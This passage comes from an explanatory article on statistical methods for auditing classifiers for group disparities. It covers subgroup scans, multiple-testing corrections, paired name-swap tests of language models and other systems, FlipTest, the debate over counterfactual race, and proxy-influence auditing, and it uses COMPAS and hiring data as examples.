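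An auditor can also tell FairTest to compare only people who share some legitimate characteristic. In half of a dataset on graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, the university admitted 32% of women and 48% of men. When the tool compared applicants within departments, the only significant gap was in a department that admitted 85% of women and 63% of men.

Because FairTest grows its tree one split at a time, it can miss disparities that appear only after two splits. With sex as the protected attribute, it would find the four-cell disparity as soon as it split the applicants by race. But suppose the classifier reversed its pattern for applicants over 40, and the two age groups were equal in size. Splitting by race alone or age alone would then show no gap between men and women, so FairTest would stop before reaching the subgroups where the gap is total.

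### Scanning for wrong predictions

Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, search for a different kind of disparity. Their method, bias scan, finds subgroups whose predicted probabilities are too high or too low compared with what actually happened. It scores a subgroup by comparing two hypotheses: that the predictions are right, and that the true odds for everyone in the subgroup differ from the predicted odds by the same factor q. The score is

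max over q of [log q × Σyᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ)]

where pᵢ is a person's predicted probability, yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, and the sums run over the subgroup. If a classifier gives 100 people a 50% risk and 65 have the outcome, the best q is 65/35, or about 1.86, and the score is 4.6. With 13 out of 20, the rate and q are the same but the score is only 0.9, so larger groups score higher for the same error.

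The scan improves a subgroup one attribute at a time. Holding the other attributes fixed, it finds the set of values for the current attribute that gives the highest score, then moves to the next attribute, stopping when a full round brings no improvement. Because of a mathematical property of the score, the scan doesn't need to try every set of values. The result may be only a local optimum, so the scan restarts from several random points, as *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) explains.

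Zhang and Neill applied the scan to COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, whose fairness has been disputed since a ProPublica investigation in 2016. They converted its 1-to-10 scores into probabilities and found the first two subgroups below. They then added prior offences to the model and found the other two.

| Subgroup | Defendants | Predicted to reoffend | Reoffended |
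|---|---|---|---|
| More than five prior offences | 1,215 | 60% | 72% |
| No prior offences | 2,085 | 38% | 29% |
| Men under 25 | 1,101 | 50% | 60% |
| Women charged with misdemeanours, with scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 38% | 21% |

The last subgroup's description is suspicious because there is no obvious reason for the model to overrate women with scores of 3 and 6 but not 4 and 5. The search may have picked the scores where chance made the gap largest. Kearns and colleagues argue that bias scan risks this kind of overfitting because it searches over all possible subgroups.

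Zhang and Neill guard against chance findings by simulating outcomes as if the classifier's probabilities were correct, then using the simulations to adjust for the number of subgroups searched. The women's subgroup passed this test with a p-value of 0.035. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) describes a later version of the scan, which also compares the top score with the highest scores expected by chance. Such a test supports the claim that some bias exists, but it doesn't correct the estimate of how large the bias is. When Zhang and Neill held back half of each of several datasets, the biases they had detected in the other half kept the same direction in the held-back data but were smaller.

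### Comparing similar people

A disparity in a subgroup may reflect differences between the people being compared. In *Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers*, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2019) try to remove those differences before they search. They call a classifier multi-differentially fair if, in every sufficiently large subgroup, people with and without the protected attribute have nearly the same chance of each outcome. The ratio of these chances must lie between e^−δ and e^δ, so a δ of 0 requires equal chances and a δ of about 1.1 allows a threefold difference.

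Their tool first reweights the records so that the two groups have similar distributions of relevant features, such as age and criminal history. It then trains a model to predict where the protected attribute and the unfavourable outcome coincide. To find the most severely affected subgroup, it repeatedly gives more weight to records that don't fit the pattern. This removes less affected people until the subgroup reaches a minimum size set by the auditor.

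In the COMPAS analysis, high risk meant a score of 8 to 10. Across all defendants, 14% of African Americans and 5% of others were rated high risk, but the African Americans also had more prior felonies on average (4.4 against 2.5). In the subgroup the tool selected, both groups averaged fewer than one prior felony, and the high-risk rates were 6% and 2%. The ratio between the rates is about the same, but a difference in criminal history is a much less plausible explanation for it in this subgroup. Unrecorded differences could still explain some of the gap, because the matching covers only recorded features. These figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data, and the 6% rate had a standard deviation of four percentage points across splits.

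### Testing many subgroups at once

If an auditor tests 58 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level and no real disparity exists, about three will still appear significant. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) provides methods that account for this. It defines a disparity as the average of some measure within a subgroup minus a target, such as the subgroup's false positive rate minus the overall rate. The methods require only the classifier's outputs and the true outcomes for people who were not in its training data.

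One method produces simultaneous bounds, meaning bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. It uses the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data:

1. Calculate the disparity for every subgroup in the audit set.
2. Draw a new set of the same size from the audit set, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. Recalculate every disparity.
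3. Record the largest upward change in any subgroup's disparity, after scaling the changes to allow for subgroup size.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and take the value that 95% of the recorded changes fall below. Call it t.

In the version the authors recommend, the lower bound for any subgroup above a minimum size is

estimated disparity − t × σ / √P

where P is the subgroup's share of the audit set and σ is the standard deviation of the measure across the whole set. A subgroup a quarter the size of another therefore gets a margin of error twice as wide. Upper bounds work the same way in reverse. Because t reflects the largest change in any subgroup, the auditor can look through all the results and quote the most striking one without invalidating the bound.

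The guarantee is exact only for large audit sets. In one simulation, the bounds were supposed to all be correct at once in 90% of trials. They were in 84% of trials with 100 cases and 88% with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès distinguish between certifying a subgroup, which means reporting with stated confidence that its disparity is within a limit, and flagging one, which means reporting that its disparity exceeds a limit. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they apply a stricter standard to certificates, capping the probability of issuing even one that is false. For flags, they cap the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false.

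The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Suppose an audit of five subgroups produces p-values of 0.004, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60, and the auditor accepts a false discovery rate of 10%. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.02, the next with 0.04, and so on up to 0.10. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold, here 0.05 against 0.06, and flags that subgroup and all those with smaller p-values, for a total of three. Limiting the chance of even one false flag to 10% with the simple Bonferroni correction would mean flagging only subgroups with p-values below 0.02, and only one qualifies.

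Cherian and Candès ran this procedure on 6,781 COMPAS defendants and 58 subgroups defined by race, sex and age (a later passage in their paper gives 48). They flagged subgroups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. A false positive here is someone labelled high risk who did not reoffend within two years. The flagged subgroups included young African American defendants and nearly every other subgroup under 25. A comparison by race alone would have missed how much of the disparity is associated with age.

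The choice of measure changed who appeared disadvantaged. Precision, the share of defendants rated high-risk who did reoffend, was at least 1.87 points higher for African American than for white defendants, with 90% confidence. The groups flagged for low precision were women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each of these groups contains the next, so the three flags may be a single finding.

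### A faster method

The bootstrap is slow on large datasets. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace the resampling with a calculation. They work out how much one would have to reweight the people in the audit set for the measured disparity to equal a given value. A value that requires drastic reweighting is implausible, and the cut-off comes from the chi-squared distribution. An approximate version avoids most of the computation.

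The methods were compared in simulations where 95% of the confidence regions should have contained the true disparities. The running times are for the whole simulation.

| | Bootstrap | Empirical likelihood | Approximate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 2 groups, 2,000 cases | 90.0% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Coverage, 10 groups, 2,000 cases | 93.3% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Coverage, 10 groups, 8,000 cases | 92.8% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
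| Time, 10 groups, 4,000 cases | 50 minutes | 28 minutes | 2 seconds |

The approximate version is extremely fast, but with ten groups and 2,000 cases it was less accurate than the bootstrap. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cherian and Candès, because it uses their basic bootstrap rather than the rescaled version they recommend. In a separate test of flagging with only two groups, at most 1.6% of flags were false on average, well within the 5% limit. The proof that the method controls false flags assumes that groups don't overlap, but they usually do in a search through race, sex and age.

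A more serious problem is that Tang and colleagues certify a model as fair if the data do not rule out a disparity of zero. In the earlier example, an employer selected 20 of 40 applicants from one group and 15 of 40 from another. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −9 to 34 percentage points, which includes zero, so the model would pass. Under Cherian and Candès's definition, the auditor could not certify even that the gap is at most 20 points. Tang and colleagues' rule makes a certificate easier to get with less data, which gives a company a reason to supply a small audit set.

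They also applied their method to COMPAS, with a margin of one percentage point. They flagged higher precision for African American men under 25 than for white defendants, and lower than average precision for women under 25 and for white defendants over 45. Their abstract describes the first finding as a higher "positive prediction rate", but they tested how often high-risk labels were correct, not how often COMPAS assigned them.

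### Reading a list of flagged subgroups

A false discovery rate of 10% is an average over many hypothetical audits. An auditor who flags 20 subgroups can reasonably expect about two or fewer false flags, but this particular list could have more, and it doesn't show which flags are false. If the auditor flags only one subgroup, the share of false flags is either 0% or 100%.

The 10% also applies to the list as a whole, so a reader cannot assume that any one flag has a 90% chance of being right. In the COMPAS audit, many of the flags were for overlapping groups of young defendants. If those are all correct, the share of errors among any flags for older defendants could be higher than 10%.

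A false flag can occur even when a subgroup has a real disparity. With a five-point margin, flagging a subgroup whose true disparity is four points counts as an error. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so it doesn't limit the rate of false flags caused by biased outcome records or an unrepresentative audit set.

An unflagged subgroup may still have a large disparity. Suppose the overall false positive rate is 30% and a subgroup's underlying rate is 45%, but the audit set has only 60 of its members who did not reoffend. If the auditor flags a subgroup only when a test rejects, at p < 0.01, the hypothesis that its rate is at most five points above the overall rate, this subgroup will be flagged in roughly one audit in five. With 600 such members, it would almost always be flagged. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes how, as subgroups get smaller, the uncertainty in each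 estimate eventually exceeds the disparity itself.

A useful report therefore separates subgroups that passed from those the auditor could not judge. This table uses invented data to show three of 13 subgroups. The limit is five points, and the intervals are wide enough to hold for all 13 subgroups together.

| People who did not reoffend | False positive rate compared with average | Interval | Result |
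|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +14 points | +7 to +21 | Flagged |
| 4,000 | +1 point | −1 to +3 | Certified |
| 60 | +10 points | −8 to +28 | Undecided |

A report that listed only flags would treat the last two subgroups alike, although the estimated disparity is ten times larger in the third.

Subgroups found through an open-ended search should be tested on new data. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 separate subgroups of 50 people, all with a true selection rate of 50%. The lowest observed rate will typically be around 27% by chance. An ordinary significance test on the same data would make this look like strong evidence of a disparity, because the test doesn't account for the search. In a new sample, that subgroup's rate would probably be close to 50%.

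Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the audit set in such cases. The auditor uses one part to find a limited number of subgroups, for example with a decision tree, and the other part to test them. Simultaneous bounds avoid the need for a split, but only if they cover every subgroup the search could have returned.

Follow-up questions prompted by the first results also need fresh data. In FairTest, the auditor sets the number of testing rounds in advance, and the software reserves a separate test set for each. In the Staples simulation, allowing two rounds instead of one reduced the number of reported subgroups from 21 to 15, and allowing three reduced it to 13. The most affected subgroup was the same each time. However, the simulation had nearly a million customers, and few employers have enough applicants to split their records into that many test sets.

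## Testing matched inputs that differ in group

An auditor can run a paired test to find out whether a classifier would treat the same people differently if they appeared to belong to another group. The auditor submits pairs of cases that are alike except for a signal of group membership, such as a name, and counts how often the decision changes.

Social scientists first used such tests on people. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they sent employers résumés with randomly assigned Black- or white-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, as Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) recount in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. If a classifier scores each case separately, an auditor can submit the same résumé twice, changing only the name, without the risk that it will notice the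 duplicate, as an employer might.

### Counting the flips

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 résumés, each once with a name associated with group A and once with a name associated with group B.

| | B version selected | B version rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version selected | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| A version rejected | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

The decision flips for 60 résumés, 40 times against group B and 20 times in its favour. The selection rates are 50% and 48%, so the impact ratio for the test résumés is 0.96, which passes the four-fifths rule. The ratio could be very different among real applicants.

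McNemar's test uses only the flips. If the name had no systematic effect, flips in the two directions would be equally likely, so the auditor would expect about 30 of each. With b flips against group B and c in its favour, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Here the statistic is 20²/60, or 6.7. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and a value of at least 6.7 about 1% of the time. The auditor therefore has good evidence that the name affects decisions, even though the ratio passes.

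The pooled z-test would have missed this effect, because it treats the two sets of résumés as separate samples and gives a z of 0.9. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because both versions of each résumé have the same qualifications, so differences in quality between résumés no longer add noise.

McNemar's test detects only a net effect. If there were 40 flips in each direction, the statistic would be zero even though changing the name might have altered 80 decisions, so a report should give both counts. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, the name change caused every flip. Language models often give different answers to identical inputs, so an auditor needs to resubmit unchanged résumés to measure how many flips occur when the name stays the same.

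### AgentFairBench

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B this way. The researchers prepared 48 short profiles of job candidates, loan applicants and emergency patients, with no names, ages or other demographic clues. They then submitted each profile in six versions, adding names that suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

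The models made 7,909 decisions, each with a score. Scores for job candidates ran from 0 to 100. Some instructions told the model to decide directly, while others told it to reason first or to simulate a panel discussion. Although the benchmark is meant for AI agents, each decision was a single response, and no model used tools.

The authors report the impact ratio and two other main measures:

- The flip rate is the share of profiles for which the decision differs between one group's version and the white man's version.
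- The score spread is the gap between the highest and lowest of a profile's six scores, averaged over profiles.

The three measures can disagree. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the selection rates. A name can lower a score without changing the decision, which widens the spread but causes no flip. Noisy scores also widen the spread, even if the names have no effect at all. These are four of the hiring results:

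| Model and instruction | Highest flip rate | Score spread | Spread divided by noise | Impact ratio | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, may ask for more information | 21% | 13.3 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Sonnet, decide directly | 17% | 5.6 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| Fable, simulate a panel | 4% | 4.2 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Llama, reason first | 4% | 2.2 | 1.89 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

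The fourth column divides the spread by the spread expected from six calls with no group effect. An earlier draft divided it by the difference between two identical calls and reported the result, about 2.4, as a substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, if they follow a bell curve. The authors withdrew the finding because this factor accounted for almost all of it.

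The p-values come from a different test. The authors shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the gap between the groups' average scores was as large as the real one. Shuffling leaves each profile's spread unchanged, so this test detects whether the same groups tend to score low across profiles. Llama's scores were widely spread relative to its noise, but the order of the groups wasn't consistent from profile to profile. The order was consistent for Sonnet and Fable, even though their spreads were no wider than noise.

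After correction for multiple testing, four of the 34 combinations of model, task and instruction showed significant differences between groups, all in hiring. In all four, white men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest-scoring group. Sonnet selected 50% of candidates with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, which was the only impact ratio below 0.8.

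This is the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, but it rests on only 24 hiring profiles and five names per group. The shuffling test also doesn't show which group the model treats differently. Morla and colleagues consider the direction of the difference the finding least likely to replicate, and they cite an earlier study in which Black women's names led to the worst advice.

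The lending and medical tests found no significant effect, but each used only 12 profiles. For Haiku, they had a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations of the model's noise, but only a 48% chance of detecting one of 0.5 standard deviations.

### Locating the affected decisions

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) uses a paired test to pick out individual decisions for human review. The method sets a person's group features to those of a privileged group, scores the person again, and flags the decision if it changes. Barach tried it on a classifier trained on US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for success in a job application. The group features were sex, race and being over 40.

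The reset changed 8% of 14,653 decisions, but it turned a rejection into an acceptance in only 0.9% of cases. The other changes turned acceptances into rejections. One likely reason is that Barach classes people over 40 as disadvantaged, in line with age discrimination law, although older people in the census data tend to earn more.

Barach then ranked decisions by how much the score had changed. A randomly chosen flipped decision had about a 96% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen unflipped one (an area under the curve of 0.963), compared with 67% when the ranking used only group membership. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the people whose rejections the reset would reverse, while choosing decisions by group membership or at random found 6%.

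These results are less impressive than they look, because Barach defines a wrongly affected decision as one that the reset changes. An auditor can already tell from the two scores used for the ranking which rejections the reset would reverse, and could find every wrongly affected decision by reviewing just that 0.9%, without the ranking. The list of reversals may still be useful to a reviewer, but the experiment provides no independent evidence that those decisions were unfair.

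### Finding realistic counterparts

Resetting sex or race works only if the classifier takes it as an input. Many classifiers don't, but they use other features that differ between groups. Changing one feature alone can also produce unrealistic records. If an auditor changes "female" to "male" in the record of someone who attended a women's college, the classifier must score a combination that was probably absent from its training data, so the result may be a poor guide to how it scores actual men.

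*FlipTest* avoids this by comparing each person with a realistic counterpart from the other group. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) find the counterparts with optimal transport, a method for matching two whole groups at the lowest total cost. With n women and n men, the auditor chooses the one-to-one pairing f that minimises

(1/n) Σ c(xᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where xᵢ is a woman's features, f(xᵢ) is her counterpart's, and c is a cost that grows with the difference between them. The authors add up the differences across all features and square the total.

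Suppose three women have 2, 4 and 6 years of experience and three men have 4, 6 and 8. Matching 2 with 4, 4 with 6, and 6 with 8 gives the smallest total squared difference in experience, 12. Matching the two identical pairs first would leave the woman with 2 years to the man with 8, for a total of 36. A woman's counterpart is therefore a man who ranks similarly among the men, and not always the man most like her. If the classifier requires five years of experience, it rejects the woman with four years and selects her counterpart with six.

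She would belong to the flipset, which contains everyone whose decision differs from their counterpart's. The auditor divides it into those who did worse than their counterparts and those who did better. With an exact pairing of equal-sized groups, the two parts are the same size if and only if the groups' selection rates are equal.

The auditor then produces a transparency report. For each part of the flipset, the report lists the average difference in each feature between the people and their counterparts, and ranks the features by the size of that difference. A second ranking orders the features by how consistently the differences go in the same direction.

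Black and colleagues tested a hiring classifier that used only work experience and hair length, and whose training method tried to equalise hiring rates between men and women. It hired 30% of 10,000 simulated women and 27% of 10,000 simulated men, an impact ratio of 0.90. The flipset revealed a problem that these rates hide:

| | Number of women | Experience compared with counterparts | Hair compared with counterparts |
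|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, counterpart hired | 715 | 1.3 standard deviations less | 0.5 standard deviations longer |
| Hired, counterpart rejected | 1,215 | 0.6 standard deviations less | 1.6 standard deviations longer |

The women who did better than their counterparts seem to have benefited from long hair. Those who did worse had more experience than the average woman but shorter hair. The model's weight on hair length is slightly larger than its weight on experience. An employer might be able to defend using experience, but hardly hair length.

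The counts are approximate because the authors trained a neural network to generate the counterparts, as exact pairings change a lot from one sample to another. With an exact pairing, the two counts would have differed by about 300, matching the gap in hiring rates, but they differed by 500. When the authors paired two samples from the same population, each of the two parts of the flipset contained about 3% of people, although ideally both would have been empty. The corresponding figures in the hiring example were 7% and 12%.

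A flip in *FlipTest* is weaker evidence than a flip caused by a name, because counterparts can differ in several features, including legitimate ones. The method can also produce poor matches when the groups are very different. In Chicago police data, it matched some older Black people with younger white people, because nearly all the white people with high risk scores were young. The classifier relied heavily on age, so some of these pairs flipped.

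### Can an auditor change only race?

The US Supreme Court has endorsed the reasoning behind paired tests. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), it wrote that courts applying the usual test of causation should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that race or sex can be changed on its own in this way.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race is a social category shaped by slavery, segregation and other history, not a trait like freckles that could be changed while leaving a person otherwise the same. On this view, race affects what the rest of a résumé means. Because many cities neglected Black schools, an employer may read the same high school diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. A researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from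 a mostly white school, but that might prompt other assumptions. Kohler-Hausmann's argument implies that no researcher can present credentials in a race-neutral way.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a similar argument against causal models in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Such a model might treat sex as a cause of which department a student applies to, and assume that this link could be removed without changing sex itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to measuring the effect of being Catholic separately from the role of the Pope, which is part of what Catholicism is. Likewise, they argue, the association of maths with men is part of what sex means in society. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) also concludes that social categories often don't allow the changes these tests assume.

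Kohler-Hausmann still accepts paired tests as evidence of discrimination, but for a moral reason. Most people agree that employers should treat applicants with the same credentials alike, whatever their race, so they object when a test shows unequal treatment. On this account, a paired test can be evidence of discrimination even if it doesn't isolate the effect of race.

One reply is that the tests change only how the decision-maker perceives a person's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, finds it too narrow, because the current employer's perception can't explain how earlier discrimination affected an applicant's qualifications. Weinberger instead says that the researcher changes a signal of race. This account doesn't require guessing how the applicant's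 life would have gone as a member of another race, but deciding what counts as a signal of race still takes social knowledge and moral judgement.

Mossé and colleagues accept that race is made up of other features but argue that it can still be a cause. They compare race to the color red in the case of a bird trained to peck at red objects. Every red object has a particular shade, such as crimson, yet its redness still explains the pecking. Similarly, a researcher can change race by changing some of the features that constitute it. The researcher must then state which features constitute race, and different answers can lead to different conclusions about whether discrimination occurred.

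In a classifier audit, this dispute affects the interpretation more than the result. The auditor knows exactly which words changed, and whether they altered the decision doesn't depend on a theory of race. The theory matters when the auditor decides what to change. An auditor who changes a name from Jamal to Greg must also decide whether to change a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution. Either choice can be reasonable, but they test different things, so the report should list every detail that changed.

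### What else a name signals

Even changing only the name can signal differences in class, birthplace and age as well as race. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their benchmark. The volunteers always identified the intended race, but 56% of their ratings of Black-sounding names indicated lower social class, compared with none for white-sounding names. For Hispanic names, 95% of ratings indicated that the person was foreign-born. Names can also suggest a person's age because they go in and out of fashion. A flipped prediction might be a response to any of these signals.

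The problem is worse when an experiment changes more than a name. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents personas from different groups and found 506 everyday scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. The personas also differed in background and personality. The researchers searched for scenarios with differences and discarded those without them, so the total doesn't show how common such differences are.

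Using several names per group helps rule out that one unusual name explains the result. When Morla and colleagues removed each name in turn, the spread in hiring scores changed by at most 3.3 points. To separate race from class, an auditor would need names that raters associate with different races but the same class.

An applicant named Lakisha who loses an interview because of her name may not care whether the classifier responded to race or class, but a court might, since Title VII covers race but not class. A test with distinctive names also provides little evidence about how the classifier treats Black applicants whose names don't suggest their race.

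### Disparities without any flips

Suppose a classifier ignores names and accepts everyone except applicants with an employment gap. If 30% of women and 10% of men have such a gap, it selects 70% of women and 90% of men, an impact ratio of 0.78. Yet swapping the names on these résumés would not change any decision. The disparity comes entirely from the employment gap, which is a proxy, meaning a feature that carries information about a protected attribute.

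Such a disparity can be large. In Barach's experiment, changing every flagged decision to its outcome after the reset raised the impact ratio from 0.08 to 0.45 for women and from 0.39 to 0.58 for non-white people. Both ratios remained far below 0.8 because education, working hours and type of employment also differed between groups.

*FlipTest* could detect the disparity in the employment example. Given 1,000 women and 1,000 men, it would pair 200 women who had employment gaps with men who had none, and all 200 would be in the flipset. But the auditor would need a test with matched résumés to learn that the classifier treats men with employment gaps just as harshly.

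## Tracing the influence of proxies

A lender that deletes race from its data may still treat applicants differently by race, because other features carry much of the same information. The classic case is redlining, in which lenders refused loans to people from certain neighbourhoods. In a segregated city, an applicant's postcode strongly predicts their race, so a lender that decides by postcode can turn away most Black applicants without recording who is Black. Changing only the applicant's stated race in a paired test would not change any of this lender's decisions.

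Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) point out in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* that if the lender deletes the postcode too, it may lose information unrelated to race that helps the prediction, and race may still influence the result through the remaining features. An auditor therefore needs to measure how much those features reveal about race, and how much of that information the classifier uses.

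### Predicting the group from the data

A classifier can produce a disparity only to the extent that someone could predict group membership from the features it receives. If those features look the same in both groups, any rule based on them will select both groups at the same rate. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned this principle into a test. (The paper, formally published in 2015, is also the source of the definition of disparate impact that Watkins and colleagues criticise.)

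The test uses the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups:

balanced error rate = ½ × (share of group A mistaken for B + share of group B mistaken for A)

Random guessing gives a balanced error rate of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 0. If 95% of applicants belong to group A, always guessing "A" is 95% accurate but still has a balanced error rate of 0.5.

A classifier's decisions can themselves serve as guesses about group membership. Take the employer who selected 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and guess "A" for everyone selected and "B" for everyone rejected. The guesses are wrong for 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so the balanced error rate is 0.40. As Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, prove, the demographic parity gap is always

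1 − 2 × balanced error rate

which here gives 20 percentage points.

The impact ratio also depends on how many people the classifier selects. If group B's selection rate is s and the ratio is exactly 0.8, group A's rate is 1.25s, the gap is s/4, and the balanced error rate is ½ − s/8. For this employer, that threshold is 0.4625. The actual balanced error rate is lower, at 0.40, because the employer's ratio is 0.60.

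An auditor can apply this test before anyone trains a classifier on a dataset, by training a model to predict the group from the other features. If the best possible model has a balanced error rate of 0.47, no classifier using those features can have a gap in selection rates above six percentage points. If a classifier selected 30% of group B, the impact ratio would be at least 30/36, or 0.83, but if it selected only 4%, the ratio could be as low as 4/10, or 0.4. Menon and Williamson therefore warn that a high balanced error rate does not by itself rule out a low impact ratio.

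Feldman and colleagues tried the test on versions of three datasets, including one from the New Haven firefighters' exam, with three types of classifier. None of the versions that passed the test produced a ratio far below 0.8, and the few that fell below 0.8 were very close to the threshold.

The guarantee holds only with the best possible predictor, so an auditor who uses a weak one may wrongly clear the data. In the worst case, finding the best predictor is as hard as finding the worst-treated subgroup. If the data fail the test, a disparity is possible but not certain, because a classifier might ignore the revealing features.

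### Features that reveal a few people

Suppose 2% of women and no men list a women's college on their résumés. Guessing sex from that entry alone gives a balanced error rate of 0.49, barely better than chance. A classifier that rejects everyone with the entry would add at most two percentage points to the overall gap in rejection rates, yet it would reject every woman who listed such a college.

In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) argues that correlation and similar averages miss such cases, and proposes judging each feature by the values that most reveal group membership. The auditor divides the feature's values into bins and finds the bin with the highest share of group members.

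The threshold for that share should depend on the size of the group. Suppose the auditor flags a feature only if some bin is at least 95% group members. For a group that makes up half the population, members must be 19 times as likely as non-members to fall in the bin. For a group that makes up 3%, they must be about 614 times as likely. Sharma instead fixes this ratio, B, and calculates the share required:

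Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the population. With B set to 19, the threshold is 95% for the larger group and 37% for the smaller one.

Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, leaves the choice of B to each company and suggests using features reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. This would make reviews more consistent but would also let through any new proxy no stronger than the accepted ones.

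### Obscuring a feature

To find out whether a classifier uses the information in proxies, Adler and colleagues alter the records to hide group membership and then rerun the classifier. An auditor measuring the influence of race would proceed as follows:

1. Run the classifier on records with known outcomes and note its accuracy.
2. Take another feature, such as income, and rank people by it within each racial group.
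3. At each rank, find the median of the groups' values. These medians form a common distribution.
4. Give each person the common value for their rank, so that the highest earners in all groups end up with the same income.
5. Repeat this for every other feature, and remove the information in race itself if the classifier takes it as an input.
6. Run the unchanged classifier on the altered records. The loss of accuracy is the influence of race.

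With two groups, the median at each rank is the midpoint. This example has three people in each group and a classifier that selects everyone with a score of at least 35.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 10, 20, 30 | 20, 40, 60 |
| Altered scores | 15, 30, 45 | 15, 30, 45 |
| Selected before | 0 | 2 |
| Selected after | 1 | 1 |

The altered scores reveal nothing about the group, but everyone keeps their rank within it.

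Categories such as occupation have no order, so the method moves as few people as possible between categories until every group has the same share of its members in each category. To measure the influence of a number such as age, the auditor divides people into age bands and treats the bands as groups. The auditor can also move the values part of the way to see how accuracy changes as the information disappears, which is why Adler and colleagues call the procedure gradient feature auditing.

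### What the audits found

Adler and colleagues first tested the method on 6,000 artificial records in which three features held the same information. Feature A was the row number, B was twice A, and C was minus A. A decision tree trained on these records used only A. The table shows the tree's accuracy after removing each feature, either by obscuring or by an earlier method from Henelius and colleagues, which randomly shuffles the feature's values among the records.

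| Feature removed | Shuffling | Obscuring |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 100% | 53% |
| C | 100% | 53% |
| Random number | 100% | 96% |
| Constant | 100% | 100% |

Shuffling measures direct influence, and it correctly shows that the tree uses only A. Obscuring also measures indirect influence, because removing the information in B requires altering A. If A were a postcode and B were race, an auditor who only shuffled the features would report that race had no influence.

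The researchers also audited models that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested within three years. The data covered 38,624 people released in 15 US states in 1994. A decision tree, a support vector machine (SVM) and a neural network all had the same three most influential features: prior arrests, age at release and time served. They also had the same four least influential features: sex, alcohol abuse, drug abuse and the number of disciplinary infractions in prison.

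In a longer journal version, also called *Auditing black-box models for indirect influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2017) examined COMPAS. They couldn't run COMPAS itself, so they trained a decision tree and an SVM to predict its low, medium and high labels from ten features, including race. Both models were about 63% accurate. Obscuring race lowered the tree's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the SVM's by only six. Because the effect of race differed fourfold between two equally accurate models, we can learn little from the experiment about how much COMPAS itself relied on race.

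A third imitation consisted of 69 written rules, 36 of which mentioned race. For half of those 36, the researchers found a version without race that predicted almost as well. But race still had some influence on 50 of the 69 rules, often through other features. Counting the rules that mention race would therefore have measured its influence poorly.

### Reading the ranking

An auditor can obscure each feature in turn and rank the features by how much accuracy the classifier loses. Accuracy and disparity can change independently, so a high rank for race is not reliable evidence of a large disparity. Suppose that in the six-person example, the people who scored 40 and 60 are the only capable ones. Obscuring the group then lowers accuracy from 100% to 67%. If the capable people are instead the top scorers in each group, accuracy rises from 67% to 100%. The original disparity is the same in both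 cases, but the group's measured influence is 33 percentage points in the first and −33 in the second.

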